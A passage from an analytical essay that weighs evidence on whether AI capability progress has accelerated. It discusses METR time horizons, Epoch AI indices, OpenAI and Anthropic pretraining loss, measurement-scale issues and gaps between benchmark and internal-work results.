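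The new tasks made the speed-up look larger but didn't create it, since later starting dates give shorter doubling times with either set of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The newest part of the line is the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. METR gave no confidence interval for the lines that start in 2024.

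*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that errors in the human times have little effect on the slope. The reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the slope.

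The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

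The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and late 2024, so their horizons probably grew faster than their ability did. After that, the scale no longer inflated their growth, but the horizon still rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 113 days. If Fithian is right, the uneven scale makes the acceleration look smaller than it was.

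### One break or a smooth curve?

Suppose a horizon doubles twice a year for two years and then four times a year for the next two. A smooth curve whose slope rises steadily can fit the same four years closely. The table lists doublings since the start, with the smooth curve fitted by least squares.

| Year | Trend break | Smooth acceleration | Ratio of the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
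| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 17.6 | 3 |
| 6 | 20 | 23.9 | 15 |
| 8 | 28 | 39.3 | 2,400 |

Over the four years with data, the faster-than-exponential curve and the curve that changes speed never differ by more than 30%, well within METR's factor-of-two error for a single AI model, but two years after the data end they differ by a factor of 15.

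A program that fits two joined lines will always find a best date for the join, so finding one doesn't show that progress changed speed. Two lines will also fit at least as well as one because they have extra parameters, as a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out. A fair comparison has to penalise those parameters.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change of speed in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits two lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new high between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines meet at 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error of 5,000 possible break dates. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterward. Two lines scored better than one on both AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines scored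 better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence that it did so at a break. Epoch compared its two-line model only with a single straight line and left smooth acceleration for later work. If the slope had risen steadily throughout, the best-fitting break would fall near the middle of the data, in December 2023. Epoch's 90% interval for the break date, March 2023 to August 2024, includes that date.

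### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The later work appeared in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) asked which curve would have predicted new models best, using four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

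For the mathematics index, Epoch used a formula much like METR's, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Estimating ability and difficulty together puts models on a common scale even when they took different tests.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time, and the other letters are numbers that the fit determines.

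| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can change once |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
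| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a constant factor per year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

In METR's data, y is already a logarithm, so the single line represents ordinary exponential growth in minutes. The curve labeled "exponential" in the table represents an exponential of an exponential.

The test, called expanding-window cross-validation, is a form of hindcasting. Epoch fitted all eight curves to the first four or five data points and used them to predict the results of later models. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the process, continuing to the end of the series. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons and in June 2024 for the Epoch index. The main score was the typical error on results from the six months after each window ended, a period Epoch had chosen in advance.

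With so few models, a single one could change which curve ranked first, so Epoch repeated the ranking after leaving out one point at a time, or a tenth of the data where it had filled in daily values. It counted a curve as one of the best if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these repetitions. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which used only the main numbered releases of three developers, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

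Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration, and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for much. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

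For any one measure, several of the steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate. Six months is also too short to distinguish curves like those in the four-year example, which diverge only after the data end. And the split depends on knowing that reasoning models were coming and would deserve their own line, which a forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known. The result supports the split as a description of what happened, but it gives much less evidence about whether the reasoning line will stay straight.

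All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A computer can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI has started to speed up AI research, the evidence should appear first inside the companies that build AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

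METR based its estimate on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

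When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the doubling would be due to an error in the starting point.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors probably helped in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public case for the 80% estimate is therefore mostly METR's judgement. That judgement deserves some weight because METR saw the data, but less than a published measurement would.

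dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the public data points by model family and argued that Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, brought a one-time jump. A jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper line. How much of the gain was a jump matters for forecasting, because moving to a larger family raises the level once and doesn't necessarily raise the growth rate.

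### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its base models' pretraining loss, which is independent of benchmarks. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for all developers. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

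Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to pretraining loss over time for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten. Even a constant rate would have been notable, because under standard scaling laws loss falls more slowly as it approaches its floor.

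However, the loss fell unevenly before 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced important results in mathematics. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took about one year, but would have taken more than three and a half years at a rate of 0.022 a year. After that the loss barely moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted how little GPT-5.2 differed from GPT-4, a model almost three years older.

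The line before the break averages a fast year and a long stall, so the rebound looks more dramatic when compared with it. From GPT-4 in early 2023 to 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year to 0.76, which is twice the slow rate and about half the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Part of the stall could be an artefact too. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and loss is an average per token. OpenAI changed how it divides text when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made later models look worse, but it can't easily explain a break two years afterward. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the graph's whole shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

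Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling over time. Two days later, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The speedup may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss never stalled before 2026. The companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly.

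### Why the measures disagree

If OpenAI's base models began improving several times faster in February 2026, one might expect a break in the trend of capability scores at that time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own Capability Index has one.

Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Benchmarks usually let a model write at length, so their scores reflect both abilities, while pretraining loss measures only the first. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from the second ability in some years and from the first in others, the loss could stall and then fall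 sharply while benchmark scores rose steadily.

Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models fits this, since large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised their scores on the Epoch index but hardly changed their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same gap in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good base models, Epoch scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores for downloadable models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore did not show up in pretraining loss, although the proportion may differ for the leading companies' private models.

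Ge and colleagues had divided AI capability into the same two parts, base models and reasoning. They were right that progress could come first from one part and then from the other, and their account of a slowdown in base models up to late 2025 seems to fit OpenAI's record. But they expected the slowdown to continue, and base models then improved faster than at any time since GPT-4.

A forecaster can't settle the disagreement by picking the steepest trend line, because loss and benchmark scores measure different things. A break in the trend of one input also doesn't necessarily cause a break in the overall trend.

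### What caused the speed-up?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's finding at Anthropic as a sign that AI is already doing a large share of the work of improving AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, infers from the doubling how much AI must be helping the researchers.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of it, then doubling the total without faster compute growth raises their contribution from 2/3 to 5/3, which is 2.5 times as much. If they supplied half, the factor is 3. Cotra rounds this to a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other causes. Better algorithms in turn take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

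research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

so doubling or tripling output with the same compute needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

The two numbers agree, but self-reports of productivity are unreliable, and the factor of ten assumes that AI caused most of the doubling. If Anthropic got part of the doubling from a better training method, the same calculation gives a much smaller number.

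Cotra concludes that the acceleration may compound, with better AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. Simply extrapolating this would mean superintelligence within a year. But AI can speed up research without making growth superexponential. For example, a tool that doubled every researcher's speed and then stopped improving would produce only one trend break.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links and asks what the Anthropic evidence says about each:

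1. Does a higher capability score yield more research labour? Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added a great deal of labour.
2. Does more labour yield more research, when experiments also need computing power? The evidence counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
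3. Does more research yield higher scores? This looks slightly stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way", which seems about right. If METR is right about the cause, a doubling shows that the feedback loop exists. But growth will keep speeding up only if the loop is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, and one year of data isn't enough to measure that.

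The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that the break in Anthropic's trend needs a new explanation. The 2024 speed-up in the Epoch index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. If AI research had sped up for everyone both times, the best scores would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Instead, each company's rate of progress has doubled once. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024, so Anthropic's may just come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later.

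Steady growth at several companies can look like acceleration when their figures are added together, if some grow faster than others. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This acceleration stops once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total.

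A single break in each company's trend is the simplest explanation of the public index scores, and it partly fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why METR, having seen the private evidence, thinks AI is responsible for most of the speed-up now. In Cotra's reading of the assessment, both could be true, with a mixture of causes starting the acceleration and AI sustaining it.

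The break in OpenAI's loss trend may have a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that it coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved its problems, it could apply the ideas it had accumulated and use the larger computers it had acquired. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

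This account predicts both the long stall in OpenAI's loss and the weaker acceleration at Anthropic, which had no such stall. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have sped up at all. Even if there was a backlog, AI may have helped clear it.

These explanations imply different things about the next year or two. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If reinforcement learning caused a single break in each company's trend, Anthropic's scores should follow a straight line at the new, steeper rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Developers could increase that spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but after that it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do. Of these explanations, only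 a strong feedback loop between AI and AI research implies that the lines will keep getting steeper.

### Why each doubling might be easier than the last

Some forecasters expect superexponential growth in time horizons even without such a loop. Todd gives the main reason, which is that the skills needed for long tasks, such as planning and correcting errors, carry over to longer ones. An AI that can manage a project lasting several weeks already has most of the skills it needs for one lasting several months, whereas going from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires many new skills. If each doubling needs fewer new skills than the one before, steady progress in skills makes the doubling time shrink. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* also relied on this idea.

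A simple model shows how it could work. Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake per hour of human-length work, notices and repairs a share q of its mistakes, and fails the task if it misses one. If mistakes happen at random, the length of task it completes half the time is

horizon = 0.69 / (1 − q) hours

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose q rises by ten percentage points a year:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Horizon |
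|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 hours |
| 60% | 1.7 hours |
| 70% | 2.3 hours |
| 80% | 3.5 hours |
| 90% | 6.9 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

Here, a skill that improves at a constant rate produces hyperbolic growth. If each year's work instead halves the share of mistakes that the AI misses, q goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5% and the horizon doubles every year, which is exponential growth. This second pattern is plausible because researchers tend to fix the most common failures first, and the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find. Whether growth is superexponential depends on which pattern AI follows, and the argument about skills carrying over doesn't show which one it follows.

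Another argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that could do everything human experts can do would have an infinite time horizon. No exponential reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such an AI by some date must expect the horizon to grow superexponentially at some point before then. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts, and it is no reason to expect such an AI by any particular date.

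Fithian's results partly test the claim that longer tasks need fewer new skills. If the claim held across METR's tasks, each doubling of length should add less difficulty than the one before. Difficulty did level off between two and 30 minutes, but after that each doubling added about the same amount. However, METR's collection has few tasks longer than a working day, and Todd's argument is about projects that take weeks or months.

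## Does the shape of the curve depend on how capability is measured?

Fithian found that a tenfold increase in time horizon can mean a small gain in ability at one point on METR's scale and a large gain at another. So the shape of a trend depends partly on the scale. The clearest example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores have risen in a nearly straight line but convert into time horizons that grow exponentially.

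Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is the S-shaped one that METR uses for success rates, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit doesn't use release dates, but the capability of the best models still rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

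To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's results. They fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. With the horizon in minutes, the conversion is

horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

Each yearly gain of 0.55 units adds 3.69 × 0.55, or 2.03, to the exponent. The horizon therefore grows by a factor of e^2.03, or about 7.6, every year, and doubles about every four months. The table starts from GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 and adds 0.55 a year. The last column applies the first formula to an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.70 and an α of 4.

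| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 1% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 3.80 | 210 hours | 99% |

The same progress is linear in the first measure, exponential in the second and S-shaped in the third. Uncertainty also looks larger on the time-horizon scale, where a range that looks fairly narrow in units, 0.45 to 0.67 a year, becomes 5-fold to 12-fold growth a year.

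### Why percentage scores flatten

The benchmark score levels off because no model can score more than 100%. It rises by 40 percentage points between years 2 and 3 but by only 9 the following year, although capability rises by the same amount both times. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones shows no slowdown, multiplying by nine each year from 1:1 to 9:1 to 81:1.

A flattening score on a single benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress is slowing, and the steep middle of the curve is equally weak evidence of a surge. Scores on real benchmarks can flatten below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. Scores may also start above zero, since guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25% right.

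Putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark, but only if the difficulty of the hard ones is estimated accurately. When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores can't show whether it is slightly too hard for them or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

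### Does capability have a unit?

Some critics think no column of the table shows the true shape of AI progress, because capability has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so we can compare the sizes of two temperature rises. Exam marks don't work like this. A student with six marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but that doesn't mean the first is 50% better, or that the gap between them equals the gap between students with four marks and two. These critics say the available measures of AI capability are like exam marks, so they can't show that capability is accelerating.

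Ho and colleagues' scale looks more scientific than exam marks, but its units come from the choice of formula. Suppose we define a new capability score

B = e^(3.69·C)

which grows 7.6-fold a year. If we replace C in the benchmark formula with (ln B)/3.69, every predicted score stays exactly the same. No benchmark result could ever favour C over B, although one grows linearly and the other exponentially. People use C because it gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, which is convenient for the mathematics, but nobody has shown that equal steps in C are equal steps in ability.

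Benchmarks also change as models improve, because designers replace tests that have become too easy and try to write ones that distinguish between current models. If the new tests spread models' scores out more or less than the old ones did, the capability curve may bend even if AI progress doesn't. The formula can separate the two effects only if its assumption about the shape of the curves is right.

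Time horizons have the same problem even though a minute is a real unit, because the minutes measure the length of the tasks rather than the capability of the model. On METR's revised scale, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two models, released less than three months apart, would be larger than all previous AI progress, which hardly anybody believes.

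Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than Fithian's own improved time horizons did. METR's graph may therefore measure general ability better than it measures human time. This fits Ho and colleagues' straight-line conversion, but it isn't independent evidence about the right unit, since both methods assume an S-shaped relation between ability and success.

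I think the critics are right about the phrase "AI capability is growing exponentially", which has no clear meaning until somebody names a quantity.

 The claim that the 50% horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially does name one, and the data support it.

### What doesn't depend on the scale

Changing the scale can't change the order of events. In the table, capability passes 3.25, the horizon passes 28 hours and the benchmark score passes 90% on the same day. The date of a concrete milestone, such as the first AI that can complete a particular project, is the same on every scale.

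A forecast of that date is less secure, because the forecaster has to decide which measure will keep rising in a straight line. Extending capability in a straight line from year 2 gives a 28-hour horizon one year later. Extending the number of minutes in a straight line through years 1 and 2 gives the same horizon 7.6 years after year 2. This is Goodman's problem again, since which continuation looks simplest depends on the terms the forecaster starts with. In practice, METR's past data help, because they already rule out a straight line in minutes.

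Sudden changes in the rate of progress also remain visible when the scale changes. If capability starts rising twice as fast overnight, any smoothly related measure also starts rising twice as fast at that moment. Gradual acceleration may not remain visible, because stretching the scale can turn it into a straight line or even a slowdown. The claim that progress sped up in 2024 therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the claim that progress is faster than exponential. It still depends on it somewhat, because analysts estimate rates over a year or more, and a scale with a kink, like the flat stretch Fithian found, can create a false break. But a false break of that kind should appear whenever a developer's models reach a certain level, so its date should differ between developers.

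### How much METR's own choices matter

Analysts who measure capability by time horizon still have to make many smaller decisions. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much these decisions affect its results. It had just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter, and wanted to know what else could change the estimates.

| Choice | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
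|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the collection | Often a factor of two either way | Also large |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly down |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | Down by about 30%, possibly 0–60% | Up by about 20%, possibly 0–50% |

Task selection matters most, because only about 230 tasks cover the whole range of lengths from one second to 30 hours. If the tasks of a certain length happen to be a kind that AI is good at, they raise the measured horizon of every model whose horizon is near that length. METR's published confidence intervals include this uncertainty but not the others in the table.

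The success curve matters because METR's formula predicts that a strong model's chance of completing a very short task is close to 100%. Models sometimes fail such tasks anyway. The fitted curve then becomes shallower to account for the failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Among the alternatives METR tried, giving all the models the same slope best predicted held-out results.

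The effect of the public tasks comes from a few results. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four public machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and the model is generally strong on problems of that type. METR thinks the gain was probably real and mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, just as many of the top scorers on a test were lucky that day. This inflates the horizons of the best models. METR can't remove the noise, so it added more, measured how much the horizons rose,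 and extrapolated backward to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with only private tasks. A simpler method, treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

Most of these corrections lower the newest horizons, but at least one raises them. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed ones increases horizons by 28 to 47%.

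The corrections affect the growth rate less. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was released nearly three years later. If the newer model's horizon is 12 hours, the horizon doubled 7.5 times over that period, or once every 4.7 months on average. If it is 5 hours 20 minutes, the horizon doubled 6.3 times, or once every 5.5 months. Cutting the newest horizon by more than half therefore lengthens the doubling time by about a fifth, and it is still shorter than METR's original seven months.

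### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. It has plenty of longer tasks that a model with a one-hour horizon fails, but it had few for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but none was longer than 30 hours. As a result, the upper end of the fitted curve depends more on the formula than on results, so the choices above affect the newest models most.

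The resulting uncertainty is lopsided. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The model's successes on medium-length tasks set a lower limit on its horizon, but there were too few longer tasks to set much of an upper limit. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't help much, because repeated attempts by one AI at one task tend to have the same result. Fithian found that 83% of the sets of such attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

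Adding longer tasks would help, but they might not continue the old scale. Difficulty could rise faster or slower with length beyond 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship between the two will continue. If the graph bent after the longer tasks were added, the cause could as easily be the tasks as the models.

### Whose hours?

METR's graph also depends on which people METR times. When Kwa and colleagues looked at a few real jobs from METR's own code repository in their 2025 study, contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Most of the people METR timed for its main tasks were likewise skilled but new to the material. A one-hour horizon is therefore best read as an hour's work for a skilled newcomer, which might take an experienced employee only a few minutes.

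If the ratio is constant, this moves the line on the graph down without changing its slope. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, AI would reach any given horizon in employees' time 8 to 15 months later than in newcomers' time. But the ratio may well shrink for longer projects, because someone who spends months on a project stops being a newcomer. The horizon in employees' time would then grow faster than the horizon on METR's graph.

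In some kinds of work, human time may be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian cites a METR study of video-understanding tasks and a 2026 study of a wide range of economically useful tasks. In both, the time a task took people was a weak predictor of whether AI could do it.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR scored all of its original tasks automatically. A trend on such tasks may not extend to work that is harder to check, a warning Epoch AI gave about its own measures.

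The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included some work of that sort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

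Yet models are improving at designing tests too. A year ago METR rated the best of them "clearly below the bar", and it rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the tests was useful, unless a test can meet the bar without being useful. The ratings are also too coarse to show how fast models' judgement is improving, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

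### OpenAI's and Google's internal data

The most direct challenge to the graph comes from records of AI at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the time horizons expected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Naam converts the Epoch index score of each company's model to an 80% time horizon on METR's scale. This horizon is 33 times as long as the one on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were too long by factors of 111 and 114, respectively.

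Naam also gives a larger ratio for OpenAI, 133, but it compares OpenAI's internal results with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it uses the same model on both sides. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The equivalent figure for Google is about nine minutes.

The twelve-minute 80% horizon is consistent with OpenAI's other results, though it sounds implausibly short beside them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. An S-shaped curve like METR's that passes through both points has a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly eleven times its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks, the ratio was about ten.

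OpenAI agrees with the direction of Naam's claim. According to Newsroom America, the company found that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's, which are easier to do and to check. The size of the gap is more debatable. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own staff take, the difference in speed between employees and newcomers could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 unexplained. Converting from the Epoch index adds uncertainty, since it yields horizons longer than METR can measure.

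Naam responds to three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's position can't explain a gap between two measurements of OpenAI's own model. Impossible tasks could explain a lot, because an 80% standard is very sensitive to them. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or data are missing. An AI must then succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. For a model with Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's tasks, that would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to seven, but the 50% horizon only from 12 hours to about six and a half. A comparison at 50% would therefore be a much better test of Naam's argument.

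Task length also matters less in OpenAI's data than a single time horizon per model implies. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of the time on complex code for running trained models. A company that assigned its agents more checks on training runs would report a longer time horizon with the same AI.

Even a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, if the gap stayed constant. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the trend in real work has a shallower slope than the trend on benchmarks, and the delay will get longer every year.

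Four months at one company is a short record, though, and the work was changing. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If employees respond to a better model by giving it harder assignments, success rates will rise more slowly than ability, even among tasks of the same length. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of old assignments.

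## What should be assumed when the causes of a trend are only partly known?

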